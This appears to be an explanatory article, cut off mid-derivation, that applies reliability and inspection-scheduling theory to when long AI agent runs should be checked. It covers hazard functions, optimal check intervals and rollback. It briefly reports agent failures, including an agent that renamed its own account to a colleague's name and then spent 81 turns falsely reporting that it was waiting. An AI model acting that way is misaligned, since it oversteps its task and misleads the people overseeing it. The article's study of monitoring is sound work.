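# Inspection scheduling for deteriorating systems and rising error rates late in agent runs

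## The question of when to check a long agent run

Inspection scheduling is the part of maintenance theory that deals with systems whose failures stay hidden until someone checks. A typical example is an idle fire pump. If its motor seizes, nobody finds out until the next test or fire. Frequent tests shorten the time the pump stays broken, but each test costs money, so the theory is used to calculate the best times to test. Under this theory, equipment that wears out should be tested more often as it ages.

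Developers of AI agents now face a similar problem. An agent may work for hours or days without supervision, and some of its mistakes show no effects until much later. If an agent's error rate rises as it works, maintenance theory seems to imply that developers should check it more often towards the end. Whether this follows depends on both the mathematics and how agents fail.

### Agents, runs and steps

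A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to act on the world. For this reason, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the program that assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls, and schedules checks and recovery. A step is one action of the agent, such as running a command or editing a file, together with the reasoning that leads to it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts steps the same way. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first step to the final output.

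The model itself stores nothing between steps. At each step the harness gives it a text, called the context, which contains the instructions and the record of earlier steps. Models accept only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long run the harness must eventually shorten the record, usually by replacing the older parts with a summary.

One example comes from *MirrorCode*, a set of programming tasks that the research group Epoch AI built with the evaluation organisation METR. The agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original, read the documentation and look at example tests. One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251, and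 the best rebuilds passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

Epoch AI gives the agent a command line, a file editor, and a tool that scores the unfinished program on the visible tests without ending the run. Each use of that tool is a check, an inspection of the work so far that can reveal an error. Another model or a person can also carry out a check. Any check can miss errors. Epoch AI holds back about a third of the tests on average, so an agent can pass every visible test and still fail at the end.

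Long agent runs are no longer unusual. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that worked on a design tool for about 25 hours and wrote about 30,000 lines of code, with automated checks at every milestone. Models still fall short on such tasks. At the end of October 2026, the best model scored 69.83% on Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), which has models rewrite working programs in another language. Each test took that model 3 hours 20 minutes and cost $46.

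### The cost of checking too little and too much

Suppose the agent rebuilding gotree spends its first hour on the code that reads input files and gets one rule of the file format wrong. Nothing crashes, and every command it writes afterwards relies on that code. This is a silent failure, one that stays unnoticed until a check or the end of the run reveals it. If the first check comes at the end, the agent has spent thirteen of its fourteen hours, and about $233 of the $251 at an even rate of spending, on work that depends on the mistake. A small repair may save some of that work, but not the parts the agent built around the wrong rule.

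Zhao and colleagues describe a smaller, real case. An agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong folder. The mistake became apparent at step 23, when the version-control program failed to save the files because they were not in a repository.

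Agents do not reliably stop when their work has gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, with a median length of 27 steps, and marked the decisive error in each, meaning the error that eventually made the run fail. The median decisive error came at step 7. They also marked the step after which they saw no correct recovery. Only 18% of the runs ended soon after that step, and the other 82% continued, most wastefully by repairing something that was not the cause. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

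Checking after every step would catch most such mistakes early, but it would lengthen the run. If a pass over gotree's tests took two minutes and the run had 300 steps (both numbers are invented for illustration), the checks would add ten hours to the original fourteen. Many of the early checks would also be uninformative, because a test of a command that does not exist yet fails however good the work is so far.

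When a person checks an agent's work, each check takes their attention. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step. Participants usually looked at the result, searched the record from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there. Searching and redoing take longer when checks are further apart, but more checks mean more time spent confirming, so total time is lowest somewhere between the two extremes. Zhou and colleagues computed the best points to check a simulated agent and tested them with 48 people. Intermediate checks cut the time to complete a task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred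 them. These results support checking along the way, but the study did not compare evenly spaced checks with checks that become more frequent as the run goes on, which is the comparison needed for long runs.

Automated checks show the same trade-off. In *Cadence* (2026), a monitor inspected coding agents every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and gave them guidance. Runs in poor condition solved 23.87% of tasks when inspected every 3 steps and 14.19% when inspected every 15. Runs in good condition gained little from frequent inspection, solving at least 88.28% of tasks at every setting. Inspecting every 3 steps used 40 to 50% more tokens (the units of text by which models are priced) than inspecting every 15.

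Agents left to decide when to check their work do so rarely. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) counted how often seven models ran a recognisable check after editing files and before the next edit. They did so for 7 to 17% of editing turns, even when checks in the same turn as the edit were included. Someone else therefore has to decide when checks happen, and that decision depends on how the risk of error is spread over the run.

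### Survival and hazard

Reliability engineers describe that spread with two functions. The survival function S(n) is the probability that the first n steps contain no error. The hazard h(n) is the probability that the first error occurs at step n, given that none has occurred before. If 80 of 100 runs get through 50 steps without an error, and two of those 80 go wrong at step 51, the hazard at step 51 is 2 in 80, or 2.5%. The 20 runs that had already gone wrong are not counted. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency NIST, compares the hazard to a speedometer reading, which gives the rate at one instant and may be different at the next.

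Either function determines the other. A run survives n steps by surviving each in turn, so

S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

When time is continuous, as it is for machines, the hazard is h(t) = f(t) / S(t), where f(t) is the probability density of the failure time. The product then becomes S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard accumulated up to time t. IEEE's *Hazard Function* notes that the hazard at all times determines the whole distribution of failure times.

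A hazard can fall, stay constant or rise, and many products go through all three phases. NIST describes a high early failure rate that drops quickly as defective units fail, then a long flat stretch, then a rise as materials wear out. Engineers call this graph the bathtub curve. Inspecting more often late in a product's life is a response to the final rise.

The Weibull distribution is the standard family of curves for all three cases. Its survival function is S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), where the scale λ stretches the curve along the time axis and the shape k determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), so it falls if k is below 1, is constant if k equals 1, and rises if k is above 1. IEEE's *Failure Rate* attributes the family's popularity to this role of k. In NIST's worked example, a car's fuel pump has a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours. At 800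 hours of use a year, about 30% of such pumps fail within five years. The hazard at the end of the fifth year is √5, or about 2.2, times the hazard at the end of the first.

For an agent, steps replace hours as the measure of run length. The table compares three hypothetical agents, each with a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

| Weibull shape | Hazard | No error in 17 steps | No error in 69 steps | No error in 138 steps | Hazard at step 138 relative to step 69 |
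|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falling | 71% | 50% | 38% | 0.71 |
| 1 | constant | 84% | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| 2 | rising | 96% | 50% | 6% | 2 |

### Why falling success is no sign of deterioration

All three agents succeed less often on longer tasks, including the one whose hazard falls. This is true of any survival function, because extra steps can only add opportunities to fail. The simplest case is an agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99, no matter how many steps it has already taken. Its chance of completing N steps without an error is 0.99^N, which is 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100, and first drops below one half at 69 steps. By 300 steps it is about 5%, even though the agent is as reliable at step 300 as at step 1. A downward slope in a graph of success against task length is therefore not enough to show that agents get worse as they work.

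Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, applied this model to METR's measurements of agents on software and research tasks. Ord measured a task's length by the time a human would need and assumed a constant chance of failure for each minute of that time. The resulting curves fitted the data about as well as METR's own, with one free parameter instead of two. Ord called the evidence suggestive and left a formal comparison to later work. The model implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is about one seventieth of the length at which it succeeds half the time. The 0.99 agent has the same ratio, since it has a 99% chance of completing one step and a 50% chance of completing about 69.

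If an agent's success rate fell faster with task length than it would under a constant hazard, that would be a sign of deterioration. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length squares the success rate, so 50% becomes 25%. A drop to 6%, as in the last row of the table, would point to a rising hazard, provided the longer tasks were no harder per step.

The calculation also treats every error as fatal, but agents repair some of their own errors. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. The hazard used to calculate a success rate should therefore include only errors that the agent fails to correct. A check also adds nothing when the agent would have fixed the problem itself a few steps later.

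### The argument for denser late checks

The case for checking an agent more often late in a run rests on five premises.

1. A rising hazard calls for shorter intervals between checks.
2. The hazard does rise within agent runs.
3. The rise comes from progress through the run, and not from which tasks happen to be long.
4. Late checks catch errors while they can still be repaired cheaply.
5. Checking is a better response than removing whatever makes the hazard rise.

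Each premise can fail while the others hold. The mathematical result that a rising hazard calls for shorter intervals depends on the resources a check uses and the harm an undetected error does. Both stay fixed in the textbook problem, but an agent run has an end, and the work at stake may be quite different at step 20 and step 280. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a single best interval, and therefore an even schedule, for agents that return to a saved state after an error.

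Whether the hazard rises during a run is an empirical question. If it is constant, even correct mathematics gives no reason to check more often near the end of the run.

Measured error rates could also climb with the step number even if individual runs don't become more error-prone as they progress. Hard tasks tend to take more steps, so a sample of late steps comes mostly from hard tasks. In that case, an operator would do better to check hard tasks more closely from the start.

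Even if the hazard does rise as a run progresses, that alone does not determine when to check. In the gotree example, the agent makes the damaging mistake in the first hour. Running many tests in the thirteenth hour might well find it, but by then dozens of commands depend on the faulty code.

How to respond to a rising error rate is a separate question from when to check. If errors become more frequent because the context has filled up with old material, starting a fresh context might prevent them with less effort than it takes to keep catching them.

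## How a changing failure rate sets the best checking times

The first premise is that a rising hazard calls for shorter intervals between checks. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan proved in 1963 that this is true under certain conditions. Their model, which is still the standard one in maintenance theory, can also be used to calculate how much shorter the intervals should become and how much money that saves.

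### The model

A system starts in working order and fails at a random time. F(t) is the probability that it has failed by time t, so F(t) = 1 − S(t), and f(t) is its density. An operator checks the system at times T(1), T(2), T(3) and so on, with T(0) = 0. Each check costs c1. From the failure until the next check, a loss builds up at c2 per unit of time. The process ends when a check finds the failure.

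For an agent, c2 is the loss from each step it takes after an undetected error. In the gotree example, a pass over the tests took two minutes and a step took about three, so c1 and c2 were roughly equal.

If the failure happens between check k and check k+1, at time t, the operator pays for k+1 checks and for a delay of T(k+1) − t. Nakagawa (2005), in *Inspection Policies*, averages this over all possible failure times and simplifies the result to

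C = Σ [c1 + c2 × (T(k+1) − T(k))] × S(T(k)) − c2 × μ,

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2, … and μ is the mean lifetime. The sum charges the operator for one check and one full interval whenever the system was still working at the start of that interval. This overcharges for the time when the system was working, and the last term takes that part off again.

### The recursion and the search for the first check

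To find the best schedule, consider moving check k later by a tiny amount and leaving the others where they are. Failures that happened since the previous check now go unnoticed slightly longer. Their probability is F(T(k)) − F(T(k−1)), and each costs c2 per unit of extra delay. On the other hand, a few failures that would have fallen just after check k now fall just before it. Their probability per unit of time is f(T(k)). For each of them the operator saves a whole interval of delay and one check. At the optimum the loss and the saving are equal:

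c2 × [F(T(k)) − F(T(k−1))] = f(T(k)) × [c1 + c2 × (T(k+1) − T(k))].

Rearranging gives the recursion of Barlow, Hunter and Proschan:

T(k+1) − T(k) = [F(T(k)) − F(T(k−1))] / f(T(k)) − c1/c2.

Each check time after the first follows from the two before it. Since T(0) is zero, the first check time determines the whole schedule, so the search only has to find that time.

1. Start with the T(1) at which the expected loss before the first check equals the price of the check, so that c1 = c2 × ∫F(t)dt, with the integral running from 0 to T(1).
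2. Compute T(2), T(3) and the later times from the recursion.
3. If any interval is longer than the one before it, reduce T(1) and start again. If any interval is negative, increase T(1) and start again.
4. Stop when the check times are accurate enough.

The search works because the recursion magnifies errors in the first check time. A first check that is slightly too late eventually produces growing intervals, and one that is slightly too early produces negative ones. This also makes the later check times very sensitive to the first. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, ran the calculation for a system with a mean life of 200 time units and got two acceptable schedules, with first checks at 122.889 and 122.941. By the fourteenth check the two were 65 units apart, at 898 and 963. Their expected costs were 95.11 and 95.21, a difference of about 0.1%, so the cost is much less sensitive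 than the schedule.

### Constant hazard

If the failure rate is constant, a system that passes a check is as likely to fail in any given period as a new one. The interval that was best at the start is therefore best again, so the checks are evenly spaced. *An Optimum Inspection Policy for a One-Unit System with Preventive Maintenance* (Adachi and Nishida, 1983) points out that even spacing is optimal only in this case.

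The best interval T for a constant hazard h satisfies

e^(hT) − 1 − hT = h × c1/c2.

When hT is small, the best interval is close to T = √(2 × c1/(c2 × h)). With a hazard of 1% per step and c1 = c2 = 1, the exact interval is 13.8 steps and the approximate one is 14.1. Munford (1976), in *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure*, also shows that the lowest expected loss equals c1 + c2 × T, the loss from one check plus the loss over one full interval. In this example it is 14.8, or about 15 wasted steps for each error.

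### When the intervals must shrink

A rising hazard alone does not guarantee that each interval in the best schedule is shorter than the one before. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan needed the stronger condition that f is a Pólya frequency function of order 2, which means that the ratio f(t − a)/f(t) rises with t for every positive a. This is equivalent to the more familiar condition that f is log-concave, meaning that a graph of log f never bends upwards.

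The proof uses the recursion. Let d(k) be the interval that ends at check k. Then the recursion says

d(k+1) = ∫ f(T(k) − u)/f(T(k)) du − c1/c2,

with u running from 0 to d(k). Under log-concavity the ratio inside the integral rises with T(k), and a longer d(k) adds to the integral as well. So if one interval were longer than the one before it, the next would be longer still. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan showed that such intervals would grow without limit, and that no schedule of that kind can be the cheapest. The best intervals therefore cannot lengthen.

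Munford relates this condition to the hazard. Log-concavity means that f(t)/[F(t+a) − F(t)] rises with t for every positive a. As a becomes very large, the denominator approaches S(t) and the expression approaches the hazard. A log-concave density therefore always has a hazard that does not fall, but a rising hazard does not guarantee a log-concave density, because it ensures the requirement is met only for very large a.

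When a system deteriorates suddenly, its density may not be log-concave even if its hazard never falls. Suppose an agent's hazard is 1% per step for the first 28 steps and 10% afterwards, with c1 = c2 = 1. The density then jumps upwards at step 28, which a log-concave density cannot do. The optimal schedule has a first interval of 15.3 steps, a second of 15.6, and intervals of 4.2 steps from then on. The second interval is longer than the first because the operator gains by placing the second check shortly after the jump. The increase is only 0.3 steps, and the intervals still shorten sharply after that check. For Weibull lifetimes, a hazard that never falls does guarantee a log-concave density, since every Weibull density with a shape of 1 or more is log-concave.

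### The square-root rule

It is hard to see from the recursion how strongly the schedule depends on the hazard. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (Keller, 1974) gives a simpler method for cases where checks are frequent. It replaces the list of check times with a smooth check density n(t), the number of checks per unit of time around t. The interval between checks is then 1/n, and a failure goes undetected for half an interval on average.

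While the system is still working, the expected cost per unit of time is therefore

c1 × n + c2 × h/(2n).

The first term is what the operator spends on checks, and the second is the loss from failures that have yet to be found. More checks raise the first and lower the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives c1 = c2 × h/(2n²), and so

n = √(c2 × h/(2 × c1)).

At this density the two terms are equal, so the operator spends as much on checking as errors cost before they are detected. Nakagawa notes that the interval has the same form as a classical inventory-control formula for how often to reorder stock, which balances a fixed cost per order against the cost of storage.

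The best check density is proportional to the square root of the hazard, so it rises more slowly than the hazard does. If the hazard doubles, the check density should rise by only 41%. A fourfold hazard justifies twice as many checks, and a tenfold hazard justifies 3.2 times as many.

The calculation minimises the cost at each point separately, so it also works if the costs change during the run. Suppose the hazard quadruples while the program being built grows so much that its tests take four times as long. The two changes cancel, so the best schedule spaces the checks evenly.

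### A worked example

For a Weibull lifetime with shape 2 and a scale of 100 steps, the hazard at step t is t/5,000, which is 0.5% at step 25, 1% at step 50 and 2% at step 100. With c1 = c2 = 1, the square-root rule gives an interval of 100/√t steps, or 20, about 14 and 10 steps at those three points. The interval halves between step 25 and step 100 because the hazard quadruples.

The operator turns a density into check times by adding it up from the start of the run and checking each time the total reaches a whole number. In this example, check k falls at step (150k)^(2/3).

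Munford and Shahani proposed another approximation in 1972. They placed the checks so that a system working at the start of any interval has the same probability p of failing before the next check. When the hazard rises, the same risk accumulates in less time, so the intervals shrink. The survival function at the k-th check equals (1 − p)^k, which gives the check times directly, so p is the only quantity to optimise. In the example, the best p is about 0.155.

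The table compares both approximations with the exact recursion and with the best even schedule, which has a check about every 13.3 steps. The bottom row gives the expected cost, measured in wasted steps. Three of these costs come from Munford's tables, and the one for the square-root rule comes from the formula for C.

| Check | Exact recursion | Square-root rule | Equal risk | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
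| 1 | 33 | 28 | 41 | 13 |
| 2 | 49 | 45 | 58 | 27 |
| 3 | 63 | 59 | 71 | 40 |
| 4 | 75 | 71 | 82 | 53 |
| 5 | 86 | 83 | 92 | 67 |
| 6 | 96 | 93 | 100 | 80 |
| Expected cost | 12.46 | 12.51 | 12.82 | 13.81 |

The square-root rule gives intervals of 14 steps near step 50 and 10 steps near step 100, close to the exact values of 13.6 and 9.8. The rule is less accurate near step 25, because the best schedule has no check before step 33. The hazard starts at zero, so an early check would almost always find nothing.

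Even spacing does 11% worse than the optimum here. It uses two checks by step 27, when only about 7% of runs have gone wrong, and after step 100 its checks are too far apart for the failure rate. The square-root rule does only 0.4% worse than the optimum, even though its first check is five steps early.

Kaio and Osaki found similar results for a gamma lifetime, another standard distribution with a rising hazard. The exact schedule cost 95.11, a square-root schedule 95.54 and an equal-risk schedule 95.39. They concluded that the differences were insignificant and recommended the square-root rule because it is easy to compute and does not require a log-concave density.

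### What uneven spacing gains

A Weibull hazard of shape 2 starts at zero and rises without limit, so it overstates the benefit of uneven schedules. For an agent, a more useful case is a run of fixed length in which the hazard moves between two positive levels. Suppose the operator repairs each error as soon as a check finds it, the run then continues, and the hazard depends only on the step number. If we ignore the few steps between an error and its detection, the cost of the run is the sum over its steps of c1 × n + c2 × h/(2n).

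With an even schedule, n is the same at every step and only the average hazard matters. The lowest cost per step is then √(2 × c1 × c2) × √(mean h). With the square-root rule, the cost at each step is √(2 × c1 × c2 × h), which averages √(2 × c1 × c2) × mean(√h). The cost of the best even schedule relative to the optimum is therefore

√(mean h) / mean(√h).

The costs c1 and c2 and the overall level of the hazard cancel, so the result depends only on the shape of the hazard's rise. The second column of the table gives the result for several shapes. The third column gives the result for the opposite mistake, in which the operator prepares for the rise but the hazard is constant. For that column, we assume the operator still gets the total number of checks right.

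| Hazard during the run | Extra cost of even spacing | Extra cost of the uneven schedule if the hazard is constant |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles in a straight line | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Rises tenfold in a straight line | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Rises in a straight line from zero | 6.1% | 15.5% |
| Doubles suddenly halfway | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Jumps tenfold halfway | 12.7% | 17.0% |
| Jumps tenfold for the last quarter | 17.0% | 13.0% |

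Matching the checking times to a changing failure rate saves little. If the rate rises in a straight line, evenly spaced checks cost at most 6.1% more than the best schedule, however steep the rise. If the rate stays within any tenfold range, they cost at most 17% more, and they reach that limit only when the rate is low for about three quarters of the run and ten times higher for the rest.

In a run of 300 steps where the hazard rises linearly from 0.1% to 1% per step, again with c1 = c2 = 1, the best even schedule has a check every 19 steps. The square-root rule shortens the interval from about 45 steps at the start to 14 at the end. Both schedules use 15 or 16 checks. The total loss is 31.5 steps with even spacing and 30.4 with the square-root rule, a difference of about one step over the whole run.

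An operator can get most of this saving without a smooth schedule. Using one interval for the first half of the run and a shorter one for the second half cuts the extra cost from 3.4% to 1.1% when the failure rate rises tenfold in a straight line.

Getting the overall number of checks right matters more than adjusting their timing to the rising failure rate. At the best density, checks and undetected errors each make up half of the overhead. Doubling the number of checks doubles the overhead from checking and halves the overhead from undetected errors, so the total rises by 25%. Halving the number of checks raises it by the same amount. In the 300-step run, either mistake adds about eight steps, compared with one for ignoring the rise. Checking 30% too often adds as much overhead as ignoring a tenfold linear rise in the failure rate.

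An operator who knows little about an agent's errors should therefore estimate the average hazard first. This takes much less data than estimating how the hazard changes, because every error in every run contributes to the same estimate.

### Published comparisons

Munford's tables, which cover Weibull lifetimes with shapes from 1 to 4 and a range of check costs, show when even spacing becomes expensive. In the worked example, a check costs 1% of the loss from leaving a failure undetected for a time equal to the Weibull scale. At that cost, the best even schedule costs 4% more than the optimum at shape 1.5, 11% at shape 2, 25% at shape 3 and 39% at shape 4. At shape 4 the hazard grows with the cube of time, so most failures fall within a fairly narrow period, and an even schedule makes many checks before that period begins.

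The benefit of optimal spacing over even spacing also depends on the cost of a check. At shape 2, if a check costs as much as leaving a failure undetected for a time equal to the Weibull scale parameter, even spacing is only 5% more expensive than the optimum. If a check costs five times as much, the difference is 0.6%. When checks are this expensive, the first one comes so late that it usually finds the failure, so the timing of later checks matters little.

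Munford also tested equal-risk schedules planned with Weibull parameters that were wrong by 10%, and advised operators to estimate the scale as accurately as possible and, if the shape is in doubt, to guess too low. A lower shape means a flatter hazard, so an operator who is unsure how fast the hazard rises should stay closer to even spacing. In *Comparison among Certain Inspection Policies*, Munford (1981) considered three simpler policies whose intervals shrink under a rising hazard, because the exact schedule is difficult to compute.

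*A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies* (Schultz, 1985) describes evenly spaced inspections as the most common policy in practice and gives a simple formula for the interval that typically keeps costs well within 1% of optimal.

### Runs that end

Unlike an agent's run, the original model has no fixed end. Nakagawa handles a fixed period by requiring a final check at its end. The recursion still applies to the earlier checks, but the operator has to find the best schedule for each possible number of checks and compare the costs.

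In Nakagawa's example, the period is 100 time units, lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with shape 2 and mean 100, each check costs 2, and each time unit of undetected failure costs 1. The best schedule has four checks, at times 44, 66, 84 and 100, and costs 12.2. Four evenly spaced checks, at 25, 50, 75 and 100, cost 13.3, or 9% more. A smooth density of checks, adjusted so that the last check falls at 100, gives times of 40, 63, 83 and 100 and costs less than 1% more than the best schedule.

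Even in this favourable case, most of the benefit comes from delaying the first check until almost halfway through the period. The interval before the last check is 16 units, compared with 25 in the even schedule. Because both schedules have four checks, checking more often late means checking less often early.

### The assumptions behind the result

Munford, like Kaio and Osaki, lists the conditions under which the theory holds. Only a check can reveal a failure, and checks must always be correct, take no time and not affect the system. A failed system must stay failed until the operator repairs it. The costs c1 and c2 must be fixed, and the operator must know the lifetime distribution. Agent runs violate most of these conditions to some degree, though some violations are easy to correct for.

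Imperfect checks are one of the easier cases. Suppose each check misses an existing failure with probability b, independently of earlier checks. The average wait for detection is then longer by a factor of (1 + b)/(1 − b), and Kaio and Osaki's version of the square-root rule multiplies the checking density by the square root of that factor. With b = 0.2, the operator should check 22% more often throughout the run. Independence is a strong assumption for agents, however. If a set of tests does not cover the rule that the agent got wrong, every pass over those tests misses the error, however frequent the passes are.

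Misses also change the best schedule for a constant hazard. After a check that finds nothing, the system may still have failed, so it can't be assumed to be as good as new. Kaio and Osaki showed that the first interval should then be longer than the later ones, which are all equal. In one of their examples, with a 10% chance of a miss, the first interval was 15.1 time units and each later one was 13.4.

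The condition that a check leaves the hazard unchanged is doubtful whenever the agent sees the result. The monitor in *Cadence* gave the agent guidance at each inspection, which may have prevented later errors as well as exposing earlier ones. The formula for n includes the value of earlier detection but not of prevention.

The original model ends when a check finds the failure, but an agent usually continues after a repair, and its hazard then depends on what the repair changed. Zacks and Fenske (1972), in *Sequential Determination of Inspection Epochs for Reliability Systems*, studied a system of many components in which an inspector replaces the failed ones and leaves the rest. With a Weibull shape of 5/4, each component's hazard rose with age, yet the best intervals stayed at about 59 hours because new components kept replacing old ones and the average age soon settled. With a shape of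 3/4, each component's hazard fell with age, and the best interval grew from 148 hours to 169 by the seventh inspection. A rising hazard therefore requires steadily shorter intervals only if repairs leave the cause of the rise in place.

The model also treats costs as fixed. A constant c2 means that every step after an undetected error does the same damage. This is wrong if an error ruins everything built on it, or if the operator has to discard all work since the last good state. The model also assumes that a check can find an error as soon as it occurs, and that the operator sets the whole schedule in advance instead of reacting to signs of trouble.

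The operator may not know the lifetime distribution. For this case, Derman in 1961 looked for the schedule with the lowest expected cost under the worst possible distribution, given only an upper limit on the lifetime. In Munford's account of the solution, with perfect checks, each interval is shorter than the one before by c1/c2, so with c1 = c2 = 1 the intervals shrink by one step each time. They shrink because many checks have already added to the total cost by the time a late failure occurs, and a shorter delay keeps that total from exceeding the total for an early failure. An operator who wants to limit the worst case can therefore have a reason to check more often late in a run even if the agent is as reliable at the end as at the start.

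## Checking rules for agent runs that can return to the last good step

The model in the previous section measures the loss from an error by the time until a check finds it. The loss is different in many agent runs, where the operator can discard everything since the last successful check and have the agent redo it. For a coding agent, version-control software can restore the files to their earlier state. This rollback also discards the correct steps that the agent took before its error, so an error wastes more work than in the inspection model, and the best interval between checks is shorter.

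### The cost of redoing a segment

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao and colleagues derive the best interval between checks for this case. The agent has n steps to complete and gets each one wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. A check follows every k steps. If any of those k steps was wrong, the check detects the error and the agent returns to the start of those k steps. Each check takes as much work as c steps.

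One attempt at a segment costs k + c. It succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k, so the agent needs (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average. The run has n/k segments, and its expected cost, measured in steps, is

T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k).

With short segments the operator pays for many checks, and with long segments the agent often has to start again. To find the best length, take the logarithm of T(k)/n, which is log(1 + c/k) + βk, where β = −log(1 − ε). For rare errors, β is almost the same as ε. The derivative is zero when k × (k + c) = c/β, and solving this quadratic equation gives

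k* = ½ × (√(c² + 4c/β) − c).

The curve bends upwards everywhere, so it has no other minimum, and the best whole number is one of the two next to k*.

If the agent gets 1% of steps wrong and a check takes as much work as one step, the best interval between checks, k*, is 9.5 steps. A 300-step run with a check every 10 steps then takes the work of about 365 steps. With a single check at the end, it would take about 6,100, because the agent has only a 5% chance of completing 300 steps without an error and would need about 20 attempts.

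This exponential growth makes long intervals riskier than short ones. In the same example, compared with checking every 10 steps, checking every 100 steps raises the cost by 127%, and checking after every step raises it by 66%.

### Young, Daly and the missing factor of 2

When both ε and c × ε are small, k* is close to √(c/ε). Zhao and colleagues trace this formula to a rule that Young and Daly developed for long computations that save their state at intervals and restart from the last saved state after a crash. In the notation used here, the Young–Daly interval is √(2c/ε), the same interval that the square-root rule gives for detection delay.

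The factor of 2 depends on how much work an error wastes. A crash stops the computation at once, on average halfway through an interval, so the machine loses the half-interval of work before the crash. In the inspection model, the loss is the half-interval between the failure and the next inspection. An agent that makes a silent error and then rolls back loses the whole interval, because it keeps working until the next check and the rollback also discards the correct steps before the error.

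The overhead per step is therefore about c/k + εk instead of c/k + εk/2, and the best interval falls about 29%, from √(2c/ε) to √(c/ε). Researchers in fault-tolerant computing had already derived this version for silent errors in large computations. Zhao and colleagues add the exact formula for work done in separate steps.

### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations. At each step the model multiplied a number by a given constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits. It got 4.9% of steps wrong on calibration chains. At that rate it should complete 44.8% of chains without checks, and it completed 51 of 100 new chains.

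The first test used a program that recognised every wrong result, and each check was counted as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Of the intervals tested, the best were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula had predicted. When a check counted as 1 call, checking every 4 steps came to 24.2 calls per chain, compared with a forecast of 24.4.

The agreement for checks that use the most calls is weak evidence. There the formula gives a best interval of 11.6 steps, which does not divide a 16-step chain evenly, and it predicts almost the same total number of calls for intervals of 8 and 16 steps (71.7 and 71.5). The approximation √(c/ε) would give 18 steps, so the exact formula is worth using when each check takes many calls.

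In the second test, Zhao and colleagues fixed a rule for selecting a policy, then compared several policies on 100 new chains each. The policies included running without checks, taking a majority vote over repeated answers, checking each step, rolling back whole segments, and combining step checks with rollback. Each check counted as 0.874 calls, the measured amount for having the model answer yes or no. The rule chose rollback every 4 steps, which used the fewest calls of the policies that met the target of at most 10% failures. It failed on 1 chain in 100 and used 25.2 calls per chain, exactly as forecast. An unchecked chain uses 16 calls but is wrong about half the time.

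These results support the arithmetic of rollback under favourable conditions. The segment check was a program that computed the right answer itself by combining the constants of several steps into one formula. Most work that people give agents has no such check. A test suite covers only part of a program's behaviour, and nobody can compute the correct text of a report in advance.

Zhao and colleagues also found that error rates varied sharply between states of the chain, so some calculations were much harder for the model than others. A retry has to repeat the same hard step, so a formula based on the average error rate predicts too few attempts. Suppose nine steps in ten never fail and one in ten fails half the time. The average error rate is 5%, for which the formula predicts 1.23 attempts per four-step segment. The true average is 1.46, which means twice as many wasted attempts as predicted.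 With c = 1, the best interval between checks falls from 3.9 steps to 2.8.

Despite this variation, the forecasts were accurate in the tests. Four-step segments needed 1.208 attempts on average, slightly fewer than the predicted 1.222. The forecasts could be less accurate on longer and more varied tasks, and an operator who knows only the average error rate should favour shorter segments.

### The price of a check

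The formula assumes that the cost of a check is fixed. This is true of a test suite, which takes the same time however many steps the agent has taken since the last pass, but not of a reviewer who has to read every step. If the cost is purely proportional to k, the operator pays the same to read each attempted step wherever the checks fall, and Zhao and colleagues show that the best policy is to check after every step.

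If a check takes a fixed amount of work v plus η for reading each step in the segment, the formula for k* still holds with v/(1 + η) in place of c. When ε is 1%, v is 1 and η is 0.5, the best interval is 7.8 steps, compared with 9.5 when η is 0.

Quick, fallible checks can also make full checks necessary much less often. Zhao and colleagues give an example of a 1,020-step run in which 5% of steps go wrong. A full check makes no mistakes and takes as much work as two steps. A quick check of a single step takes as much work as 0.2 steps, misses 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of correct ones. Full checks alone work best about every 5 steps, and each step of progress then takes as much work as 1.81 steps. With a quick check after every step, a full check is needed only every 51 steps, and the work per step of progress falls to 1.41 steps.

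That is a saving of 22%, but only if the quick check misses every kind of wrong step at the same low rate. When GPT-6 Astra did the checking, it accepted natural and artificial mistakes at different rates. A quick check that looks reliable on artificial mistakes may therefore miss more of the agent's own.

### When the error rate depends on the step

To ask whether late checks should be closer together, the operator needs a version of the formula in which ε can change from step to step. Let ε(m) be the error rate at step m. The chance of getting from a checked state at step i to step j without an error is

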